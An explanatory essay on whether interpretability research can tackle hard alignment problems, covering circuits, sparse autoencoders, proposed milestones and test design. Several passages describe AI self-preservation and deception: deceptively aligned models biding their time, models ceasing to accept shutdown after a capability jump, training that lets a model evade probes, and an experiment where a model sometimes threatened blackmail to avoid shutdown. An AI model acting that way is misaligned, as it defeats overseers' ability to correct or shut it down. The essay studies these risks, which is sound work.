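# Milestones that would show interpretability addressing the hard problems of AI alignment

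## What is interpretability, and which alignment problems are called hard?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. One part of it, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms that a neural network has learned. This is needed because developers don't write these algorithms themselves. They design a training process that adjusts the network's numerical weights until it performs well, and in almost all cases nobody understands the resulting procedure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, sets a demanding standard for understanding a network: knowledge of its mechanisms must let someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it.

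Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Many interpretability researchers hope to help solve it, since examining a model's internals might reveal goals that its outputs do not. Critics reply that the field has mostly explained things that were easy to explain.

### Activations, circuits, probes and steering

A language model predicts how a text continues. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a well-trained model predicts "Paris". To do this, it converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The layers add to these numbers using attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and small feed-forward networks, which process one token at a time. The intermediate numbers are called the model's activations.

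To find out where an answer like "Paris" comes from, researchers interfere with the activations and watch the output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this by running a model three times on the same sentence. In the first run they saved every activation. In the second they added random noise to the tokens naming the subject, so that the model tended to lose the answer. In the third they kept the noise but put a single saved activation back. The importance of that activation is the difference it makes:

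effect = P(right answer, noise, activation restored) − P(right answer, noise)

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward networks in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect at that position.

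Meng and colleagues then altered the weights of one such feed-forward network in another model, GPT-J, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to new wordings. Given a prompt about travelling to the tower from Berlin, the edited model continued as if the tower stood in Rome. However, *But is it really in Rome*, a follow-up investigation on the forum LessWrong, reported that the edit works only if the prompt names the tower. Without the name, the edited model continued as it had before the edit and wrote about the Colosseum. So the researchers had found a place where they could change the answer, but they had not found everything the model has learned about the tower.

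The field's basic vocabulary comes from the 2020 article *Zoom In*. A neuron is one number in a layer's list of activations. A feature is a direction in those activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In the running example, "located in Paris" would be a feature, and the circuit would be the route by which feed-forward networks retrieve it at the word "Tower" and attention carries it to the end of the prompt.

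A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property. For example, they could collect sentences about landmarks in France and elsewhere, label them, record the activations and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is present in the activations. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe measures correlation, so its success doesn't establish that the model uses the information. A probe also finds only properties that somebody thought to label.

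Steering changes the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a direction to them. Adding a "Rome" direction might turn "Paris" into "Rome" without changing the weights. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a related intervention on the company's model Claude, in which researchers replaced the internal pattern tied to the word "France" with the one tied to "China". With this single swap, Claude answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency with Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because changing the pattern changed the answers.

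### Why researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders

Early researchers hoped to read a network neuron by neuron, with each neuron standing for one thing, but most neurons turned out not to work that way. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The problem is widespread. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, only 5,203 explanations (under 2 per cent) captured more than half of a neuron's variation.

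The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network trained to represent five features in two dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, and when all the features were active often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was active only rarely, the network represented extra ones at oblique angles. This causes interference, because one active feature then looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time, so the interference does little harm. Language suits superposition because most topics are absent from most sentences. A neuron that takes part in many feature directions will respond to many unrelated things.

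Training can also produce neurons that respond to several features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example of one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, A to D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its prediction among three tokens, for an average loss (prediction error) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. After several attempts to train models whose neurons each respond to a single feature, the team concluded that ordinary language-model training works against such neurons.

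They therefore left the model as it was and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to translate its activations. The autoencoder rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of the corresponding feature on the current input, and b is a constant offset. Training penalises both the gap between the sum and the true activations and the total strength of the active features. The second penalty pushes most of the f values to zero, so a few features must account for each input. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activations, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely. Many of these features had a recognisable meaning that no single neuron matched.

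A researcher infers what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most, and can then check the guess by steering. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude described its own physical form as the bridge. In his talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, given when researchers had only recently applied sparse autoencoders to large commercial models, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites this case as good evidence that the features are real structure. However, rewriting activations as features loses some information. Researchers gauge how much by running the model on the rewritten activations and measuring how much of its performance remains, a figure they call loss recovered.

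### The problems that critics call hard

Finding the Eiffel Tower fact is a typical easy problem. The researchers knew the fact beforehand and could see it in the model's output, and a wrong explanation would have harmed nobody. Removing a known bias is similar. Nanda describes a probe that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. When researchers deleted the gender-related features, the probe improved. Here too, they knew about the fault in advance and could measure whether they had removed it.

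A deceptively aligned model behaves well because people are training or watching it, while it pursues other goals. Its outputs during testing would match those of an aligned model, so testing by conversation might never distinguish the two. Nanda thinks it very plausible that developers will one day build a highly general system that seems aligned and be unable to tell whether it is "just biding its time".

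A 2026 experiment illustrates part of this worry. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model never blackmailed the executive, but internal patterns tied to the words "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything. When the researchers switched such patterns off, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This suggests that a model's good behaviour in an evaluation can depend on the evaluation being recognisable, although switching the patterns off may have disturbed more than the model's recognition of a test. The experiment doesn't demonstrate deceptive alignment, because it doesn't establish that the model had a hidden long-term goal.

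Another hard problem is that a goal learned in training may fail to carry over to new situations. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about alignment, explains it by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it produced hunger and sexual pleasure, which served that end well enough at the time. When humans became able to reason about genetic success, they did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing. A model may likewise learn habits that match its developers' wishes in training but not in other situations.

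Soares expects this to happen abruptly. His term "sharp left turn" refers to a jump in general capability that breaks alignment. He argues that training tends to converge on competence because many different tasks reward the same skills of accurate reasoning, since the same regularities of the world underlie them all. Nothing comparable pushes a system towards any particular goal. A competent system also has a reason to avoid being shut down whatever its goal is, since it can achieve little once it is off, and this works against any training to accept shutdown. Soares imagines a developer whose models follow instructions in simulated worlds, let designated characters remove them from games and answer moral questions correctly. The developer concludes that alignment was easy. When the models then become far more capable, they keep their reasoning skills but stop accepting shutdown.

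It is also hard to oversee a system that can outdo its overseers in biology or engineering, because they cannot reliably judge its work by reading it. Soares adds that people will probably have to master the problem before they have had much practice with generally intelligent systems, because he thinks an early mistake could kill everyone. Engineers ordinarily learn from failures, but he doubts that alignment researchers will have that chance.

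### The charge, and who rejects it

Soares criticizes nearly all alignment research, not interpretability in particular. Much of the case against interpretability comes from inside the field. Sharkey and colleagues use the phrase "streetlight interpretability" to describe how researchers who trace circuits have picked tasks that are simple to define and study. Attempts on arbitrary tasks have been less successful. They also report that a circuit can match a model's average behaviour on a task while describing individual cases poorly. Such a circuit could fail to explain misbehaviour that occurs only rarely. Sparse autoencoders may also omit a concept that an investigator needs. For example, those trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts have one.

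Together, these admissions and Soares's argument raise a serious concern that more interpretability successes on present models would increase confidence without making AI safer. Interpretability has succeeded where researchers knew what to look for or could check the answer against the model's outputs. A deceptively aligned model's outputs are misleading, and the relevant concepts may not have been labelled. If capability jumps, explanations of the earlier system may also fail to describe the later one. Soares predicts that models will keep improving on measures of alignment before the turn, creating this false sense of security.

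Some researchers do not accept that the problems divide so neatly. Nanda expects important functions to occupy a prominent and orderly part of a network, and pursuing goals is among the most important functions of a system that has them. If he is right, a dangerous goal could be easier to find than many trivial facts. He concedes that nobody had tested this, and he wants interpretability to provide additional evidence because he doubts that it can provide proof. Despite their criticism, Sharkey and colleagues think that even shallow signals could help. For example, a detector that cannot distinguish a model recognising deception from a model engaging in it would still flag the second case for a closer look.

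Anthropic's work makes the distinction less clear in practice. The method that turned France into China also exposed the dependence on "fake" and "fictional", so a tool demonstrated on geography also helped show how a model behaves when tested. The method is limited, though, because each pattern it reads is tied to a single word, and these patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

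Much of the disagreement is about whether the turn will be sharp. People who expect gradual progress tell Soares that somewhat weaker systems will arrive first, and that evolution is a poor guide because it was a clumsy optimiser or because human dominance came from culture. If they are right, today's easy problems are plausibly early versions of the hard ones, and work on them should count as progress on the hard ones. Soares concedes that, because he expects little further warning, people who doubt his position now may keep doubting it until it is too late. He names some things that could change his mind, including a technical understanding of intelligence.

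## What milestones have been proposed, and what makes a test hard?

A technical understanding of intelligence would be a hard milestone to check, because people could argue for years about whether anyone had reached it. Other researchers have proposed milestones that are easier to judge, some of which concern a single result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, opened a prediction market on whether interpretability would reveal something nobody knew, and the researcher Stephen Casper made ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. Other proposals are meant for grading the field as a whole.

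### Hubinger's tech tree

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed the most detailed scale in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). In strategy games, a tech tree is a chart of which technologies a player must develop before others. Hubinger drew one for interpretability because he thinks developers who cannot watch how training changes a model's internals must get those internals right on the first attempt, which he doubts people can do.

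His tree has eight levels along two axes. One axis is how much of a model researchers can make claims about, and whether the model is trying to deceive them. The other is how well they understand training, which ranges from inspecting only a finished model, to following its development, to building tools that stay accurate even after developers train a model against them.

| Researchers can make claims about | Finished model | Training process | Tools that survive training |
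|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen parts of a model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| A whole model that is not deceptive | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| A whole model that is deceptive | (within level 7) | Level 7 | Level 8 |

The step from the top row to the middle one is the step from what Hubinger calls best-case to worst-case transparency. He illustrates it with neurons that detect cats:

best case: is_cat_detector(neuron_8_10)

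worst case: ∃n: is_cat_detector(n)

The best-case claim is about one neuron, so a researcher can settle it by studying that neuron. The worst-case claim is that a cat detector exists somewhere in the model. Finding one proves the claim, but disproving it requires ruling out every neuron. Safety claims usually require this kind of disproof because developers need to know that no part of the model is dangerous. A commenter on the post found the names confusing and suggested "partial" and "comprehensive" instead.

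At level 1, researchers can explain most of the important parts of most trained models. Hubinger saw no obstacle to this except scale, but thought it would do little directly for alignment. Deception could occur in the unexplained parts, or in interactions between parts that researchers understood only individually. A model that knew about interpretability tools could also adopt a simple policy of seldom thinking about deception.

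Level 2 adds an explanation of why the model developed as it did. Hubinger's main example is Olsson and colleagues' finding that nearly all transformer language models change abruptly early in training, when some attention components learn to continue repeated patterns. If "A B" has appeared in the text, these components predict B after the next A.

Level 3 concerns using a tool to correct a model. Suppose a tool indicates that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers add a penalty to training whenever the tool gives that reading. Training can lower the penalty by removing the model's interest in coins, or by changing how the model represents that interest so that the tool no longer detects it. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that a model can escape a probe by rotating a concept to another direction or dispersing it. The model need not intend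 this, because training favours any change in the weights that lowers the penalty. In 2022 Hubinger considered progress on this level essentially nonexistent. He suggested starting with a small model, training it until every attention component counts as a copying component by some standard measurement, and then checking whether the model really only copies.

Levels 4 to 6 cover the same three tasks for a whole model that isn't trying to evade the tools. At level 4, researchers could determine whether the model encodes a particular fact or algorithm anywhere, even without an input that would bring it out. At level 5, they could also watch a misaligned goal develop and trace what in the training caused it.

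Level 6 is where Hubinger begins to think that a solution to alignment is within reach. Developers could train a model to contain nothing with a given dangerous property and trust the result. The tools would still fail on a model that was already deceptive, so he proposes using them earlier, to stop a model from developing a precursor that deception depends on. For example, a model that plans only a short way ahead may have no reason to bide its time. This works only if the precursor is necessary for deception, and Hubinger points out that it may not be. A model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself and so behave much like one with a long horizon.

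At the last two levels, the tools must work on a model that is trying to evade them. Level 7 would let researchers detect deceptive alignment as it develops, and level 8 would let them train it away. Hubinger guesses that it is harder to build tools that withstand a deceptive model than tools that withstand training. Training makes small, local adjustments that researchers might learn to follow, whereas a deceptive model can reason about how to avoid detection. It could decide to act aligned until something very strange happens and only then reconsider, all without knowing how its activations encode its thoughts. He compares this to a person learning to fool a lie detector. As a counterargument, he notes that training has direct access to the weights and uses far more computation than the model does when it runs.

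The tree has no separate level for inspecting a finished deceptive model, because Hubinger suspects that researchers could understand such a model only by following its training and catching it while it planned its evasion. One commenter replied that this is a reason to think following the training would be sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

The risk of deception also undermines levels 4 and 5. Their tools are accurate only on models that aren't deceptive, and researchers can't use them to tell whether a model is deceptive. A clean result would therefore be consistent with either an aligned model or a deceptively aligned one.

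Hubinger expects progress at the lower levels to help with the higher ones. For example, he suggests that researchers could explain more and more parts of a model until none remains, then check the worst-case property directly. The commenter who preferred "partial" and "comprehensive" disagreed, expecting comprehensive interpretability to need a fundamentally different approach and partial progress to leave most of the hard part untouched. The commenter thinks researchers first need a way to identify chunks of a network that interact with the rest only through a limited channel, so that they can rule out every other interaction. Separate explanations of the parts don't provide this. Hubinger's own warning about deception hidden in interactions between well-understood parts partly supports the objection. But he makes a good point in reply, that people who have never properly understood one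 part of a model will easily fool themselves about the whole.

Another comment raised doubts about whether reaching a level with one kind of model would carry over to others. Researchers might reach level 6 quickly for small image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, but nobody knows how much of that progress would transfer to language models, or from today's language models to their successors. Soares's worry about a jump in capability is a more alarming version of the same doubt.

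### Casper's five tiers

A researcher could climb Hubinger's tree without showing that the new understanding was useful for anything. Casper, who had written a long series of posts arguing that mechanistic interpretability was struggling to be useful, proposed a scale in October 2024 that grades research by exactly this. It has five tiers:

1. Pontification: researchers look at their results, assert an interpretation and treat that as success.
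2. Basic science: they use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and the prediction turns out to be right.
3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations: they do something of a useful kind, but on a toy problem, a hand-picked case or a task that suits the method.
4. Useful engineering: they do a useful task better than other techniques can, or at least competitively.
5. Net safety benefit: the tool is useful in practice, and it reduces risk more than it helps developers build more capable systems.

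Casper placed most of the good recent work in the third tier. He included the Golden Gate version of Claude, which he called impressive, though he wished Anthropic had tried to make a model forget something instead. He thought more highly of an experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed a known gender bias from a small language model. It was a toy task, but their method did not need labelled examples that separated gender from profession. This resembles debugging a real model without knowing exactly what to look for.

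Casper thought the field had barely entered the fourth tier. His one clear example was a 2023 study in which researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing program, and taught them to skilled players. He was not convinced by another candidate, a method of adapting models, because interpretability research had inspired it without supplying any specific mechanism that it relied on.

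Nobody had reached the fifth tier, and he wrote that unless somebody did, the field would have been wasted effort from a safety standpoint. He expected interpretability to favour defenders, since its techniques should make it easier to remove a capability than to add one. But he had little confidence that the leading companies would use them only for safety. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company would try to gain a unique commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries that value explanations for decisions.

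A result can rank high on Casper's scale and low on Hubinger's. The chess study was useful engineering by Casper's standard, but it required only best-case understanding, because the players could benefit from a few new concepts even if the researchers had missed others. A test that is relevant to deceptive alignment has to be demanding on both scales.

### Amodei's 2027 target

In the same essay, published in April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His longer-term aim is a "brain scan" for new models that would look for tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick a model into breaking its rules, among other problems. Developers would use the scan alongside training, as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again.

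Amodei was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. The 2027 goal must therefore be either less than the full scan or more optimistic than this bet. He wanted faster progress because he thought AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had so far found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, about 3 per cent at best of the billion or more concepts that Amodei believed even a small model might contain.

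The wording of the goal would make success hard to judge, because Amodei did not say what rate of missed problems or false alarms would be acceptable. A scan could also find most problems but miss every case of deceptive alignment, which other methods are least likely to catch. Amodei compares testing for deceit through conversation to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* accepts that a model's outputs are weak evidence of its alignment, but argues that people wrongly assume that studying its internals avoids equally fundamental problems. Superposition and errors in the best available tools prevent very confident conclusions, even if models cannot deliberately disguise their thoughts. A scan of a model's internals could still be useful, but these limits count against treating a clean result as proof that the model isn't deceptive.

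It is also hard to say what the scan should detect. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes and largely endorses a definition of misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. The definition covers scheming that leaves the output looking harmless. But full understanding, under this definition, might require interpretability tools that don't yet exist. If so, nobody can yet count a model's problems, so nobody can say whether a scan has found most of them.

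Anthropic's later commitments were more modest. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records a goal, set in February 2026 with a target date of 1 October, to assess its models' alignment with both interpretability and other techniques. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had only moderate confidence in achieving the interpretability parts of the goal, but high confidence in the rest. It also warned that interpretability work on a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

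Anthropic retired this goal on 19 October 2026. In its update, the company described interpretability as an important part of its alignment assessments and said that all its recent system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) include interpretability evidence (Anthropic, 2026). It had also tested its assessment methods on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It did not set a new alignment goal, saying it wanted more time to consider which goals would be most effective.

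The February goal and the October update don't mention the 2027 target, so Anthropic has not declared it met or withdrawn it in either one. The update also doesn't make clear whether Anthropic met the February standard. Anthropic can include interpretability evidence in every system card even if it would have learned the same things from the models' behaviour.

### Five properties of a hard test

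These proposals disagree about what matters most, but they point to five properties that separate a hard test from an easy one.

In a hard test, the investigators don't know the answer beforehand, either because nobody does, as in a scientific discovery, or because only the test's designers do, as in a blind test. Investigators who know what they ought to find can keep searching until something fits and then stop.

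The task also must not be chosen for how well it suits the method. Casper's "streetlight" tier is named after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there, and Sharkey and colleagues use the same image. If researchers try twenty tasks and publish the three that worked, readers learn little about how the method would do on the next task. To prevent this, an outsider can choose the task, or the researchers can announce it before they begin.

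A test should compare interpretability with simpler methods on the same task, with the same information and similar effort. Otherwise a success may only mean that the task was easy. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams had to identify it. Several teams succeeded, some making good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but his account doesn't establish whether those teams needed the tools. Casper made the comparison with simpler methods a condition of his later forecasts about sparse autoencoders, and said he would have given much higher probabilities without it.

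A hard test should use a failure that arose from ordinary training. People planted the failures in Amodei's exercise and in Anthropic's tests with deliberately misaligned models. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that developed along with everything else the model learned, because its designers decide what it is and how the model learns it. But natural failures are difficult to use in blind tests. Somebody must know the answer to mark the investigators' work, and planting the flaw is the simplest way to know it. One alternative is to have investigators record their findings when a model is new, and to mark them after its faults have come to light in use.

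Lastly, the claim under test should cover the worst case. Finding a flaw shows that a tool can work, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it means when the tool finds nothing. *The Story So Far* illustrates this with the example of a probe for the concept of a cat. Its builders cannot record the model in every context, and the model may have separate concepts for cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor. If the probe detects nothing, perhaps only one of these concepts is inactive. The strongest form of this property requires a tool to work on a model that is trying to evade it.

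### Editing a known fact

The Eiffel Tower edit fell short of a hard test because Meng and colleagues knew the fact in advance and never had to work out what the model believed. They did not know where in the network the fact was, so their finding about the middle layers was a real discovery. In a harder version, someone else would change a fact in the model without saying which one, and the investigators would have to identify it from the model's internals.

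The task also suited the method, since "The Eiffel Tower is in" has a one-word answer and a clear subject to disturb with noise. For a tendency to deceive, it isn't obvious which words a researcher should disturb or which probability to measure.

Of the five properties, comparison with simpler methods is the one fact editing can most easily satisfy. A developer could instead train the model further on sentences that place the tower in Rome, or state in each prompt that it is there. Researchers can score every method on whether the change carries over to new wordings and leaves other facts unchanged.

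The model had learned the tower's true location in ordinary training, and the researchers then made the model get it wrong, so they were not repairing an existing failure. A natural failure would be a falsehood that a model had learned from its training text, or knowledge that its developers never wanted it to have.

The edit clearly fails on the worst case, because it did not carry over to a prompt that left out the tower's name. Hubinger cites this work as a step towards worst-case transparency, but cautions that it covers only knowledge that researchers already have inputs to elicit.

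This hardly matters for a fact about the Eiffel Tower, but it would matter a great deal for a step in making a biological weapon, because a malicious user would need only one prompt that still worked. A hard version of fact editing would start with a model that had acquired dangerous knowledge in ordinary training. Investigators would have to identify this knowledge without a list of topics to check, then remove it so thoroughly that no prompt could recover it. They would also have to do this better than developers could by training the model to refuse.

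## Has interpretability revealed an algorithm or concept that nobody knew?

The Eiffel Tower experiment also prompted Yudkowsky's prediction market, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*, where he argued that early AI researchers could have stored the tower's location by hand, with a statement such as in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome). GPT-J's directions to the tower from Berlin were more impressive, but Meng and colleagues had not explained how it produced them.

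His market, on the website Manifold, therefore lets traders bet play money on whether, by the end of 2026, anyone will have decoded a pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to researchers in AI and cognitive science in 2006. The price serves as a probability, and it stood at 26 per cent in a copy of the page from May 2026.

### What Yudkowsky would count

Yudkowsky picked 2006 as an arbitrary date before the rise of deep learning. A map inside a language model, with coordinates for the tower and a boundary for France, would not count, because video games stored places that way long before then. He says finding one would still be a triumph. He also excludes algorithms that neuroscientists knew by 2006 and old statistical methods such as linear regression and nearest-neighbour search, which labels a new case by looking at the most similar stored ones.

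Earlier AI methods never produced a program that could invent a funny joke or hold a realistic conversation. Yudkowsky wants researchers to decode some of the thinking that lets language models do these things. A clarification from January 2025 gives "being able to talk like a person" as an example of an ability that no earlier algorithm had and that nobody can explain.

He will decide the outcome by his own judgement, so the price partly reflects how traders expect him to rule. Someone who expects impressive research but thinks he will judge it strictly would bet on "no".

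People may call a result a discovery because it was new to the investigators, because it was new to science, or because it explains an ability that only modern models have. The market's wording requires a pattern that was new to science, and Yudkowsky's account of the market's purpose adds that the pattern must explain such an ability. Most candidates so far were new to their investigators, but far fewer meet either of the other standards.

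### Addition on a circle

The best-understood candidate comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder, as on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Their main model had a single layer and learned to add numbers modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on the other pairs too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

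Nanda and colleagues examined the weights of a network that had learned to add without being given a method, and found that it placed each number on a circle and added by rotating.

The method is easier to follow with a smaller modulus, such as 7, where 5 + 4 leaves a remainder of 2. Seven numbers share the circle, so each step is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. This puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle:

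5: cos A = −0.22, sin A = −0.97

4: cos B = −0.90, sin B = −0.43

It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

The point with this cosine and sine is at 102.9°, the angle that represents 2. The network doesn't need to subtract 7, because a full turn around the circle has the same effect.

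To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. With 113 numbers on the circle this margin almost vanishes, because the closest wrong answer scores about 0.998. The network solves this by repeating the calculation with larger steps, so that the numbers go around the circle several times, and adding up the scores. In the small example, a second calculation with steps of 102.9° already widens the gap considerably:

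| Candidate answer | Score with 51.4° steps | Score with 102.9° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The real network used five step sizes, or frequencies. When the researchers deleted these five, its performance fell to chance. When they deleted all the others, it improved slightly. They also replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, and the error on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This is unusually strong evidence for an explanation of a neural network, because the formula is more accurate than the network it describes.

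Later work suggests that the circle is a common solution but not the only one. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by removing noise, to add numbers shown as pictures, and found the same trigonometry in it. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that researchers have found other methods of addition in networks without attention.

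Nanda and colleagues had to discover the network's method for modular addition, and the method was a new fact about what networks learn. But the trigonometry it uses is centuries old, and any computer in 2006 could do modular addition, so by Yudkowsky's standard this is an old pattern in a new place. The researchers also chose the task themselves, and its neat mathematical structure made it a good place to look for a tidy algorithm.

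### Casper's two challenges

Casper wanted a test in which the investigators could not choose the task. In February 2023 he invented two secret rules for labelling data, trained a small network on each, and challenged people to recover the rules from the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both within months, sooner than Casper expected. Several others who tried told him they were stuck.

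One network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper's rule compared each image with a particular picture of a 1. Images very similar to it or very different from it went into one class, and the rest went into the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found one group of neurons that responded to the picture and another that responded to its negative. If either group was active enough, the network chose the first class.

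They checked this explanation with causal scrubbing. If two images are equivalent according to the explanation, replacing a neuron's activation on one image with its activation on the other should not change the output. When they made many such swaps at once, 93 to 94 per cent of the network's labels stayed the same. Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. But he regretted giving the picture of the 1 as a hint, because it allowed someone else to find the rule just by experimenting with inputs and outputs.

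The other network was a one-layer transformer that labelled pairs of numbers. The labels came from a deliberately awkward rule. It compared the square of each number with a multiple of the other's square root, added a term that rose and fell in a cycle, and made a further correction in some cases. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out most of what the network did, and it didn't use this rule. Instead, the network assigned every number two strengths, added each strength across the pair, and gave the label 1 only if both totals passed a threshold. In effect, it had memorised the outline of the labelled regions and filled in the gaps from nearby examples.

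Casper marked this challenge as solved with an asterisk. He had asked for the rule, and the solvers instead gave a strong argument that nobody could feasibly recover it from the network. He accepted this because he thought the work was thorough enough to deserve the win. He still wanted to know why the network's mistakes clustered along the curved edges of the regions.

This result is good for someone checking a model's safety, because they need to know what the model does, and a rule it never learned would not help predict its behaviour. The result is worse for people who hope to learn about the world by studying trained models, an idea known as microscope AI, because a network can make accurate predictions without containing any compact rule that a human could learn.

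Casper thinks that results like the addition circle encourage people to imagine that networks are full of neat programs, when they may mostly interpolate between examples. He therefore expects little from attempts to thoroughly explain how large models do tasks that weren't picked for convenience. One toy network is weak evidence for this. His rule was so irregular that memorising its outline may have been the easiest solution, and neat rules could work well more often on real data. But the two transformers had similar designs, and only the one with a neat task is known to have learned a neat algorithm.

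Since Casper wrote both rules, neither could have been new to science. The challenges tested whether investigators could find something they did not already know, and the digit network shows that they sometimes can.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

Microscope AI has had more success in chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human examples, and became far stronger than any person. There was no particular reason to expect its concepts to match human ones. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that strong players lacked.

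Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so the researchers could not train a probe. They used AlphaZero's own choices instead. From a given position, they compared its activations along the line of play it preferred with its activations along a worse line. They then searched for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that scored the preferred line at least as high in every pair:

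v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

Here z stands for the activations. A direction that satisfies this condition across many positions may represent something AlphaZero uses to choose moves.

Many such directions would be familiar ideas or useless to people, so the researchers filtered them. They kept concepts that another network could learn from example positions, which suggested that the concepts were teachable. They also required that activations from AlphaZero's games capture the concept better than activations from human games did. Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the remaining concepts and studied AlphaZero's moves in further examples. All four did better on the new puzzles they attempted afterwards.

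The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Its significance statement, reproduced in New Savanna's *Humans learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero* (2025), describes the result as "machine-unique knowledge". Four players are a small sample, and some of their improvement may have come from practice on this kind of puzzle. The novelty filter also relies on comparison with recorded human games, so it cannot exclude an idea that a few players understood but rarely used.

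Even so, the AlphaZero study is the most convincing case of interpretability finding something new to science. It doesn't qualify for Yudkowsky's market, because AlphaZero is not a language model. It's also unclear how the finding bears on modern abilities. Chess programs could beat world champions before 2006 by searching huge numbers of positions, and the study doesn't establish how much of AlphaZero's additional strength came from these concepts.

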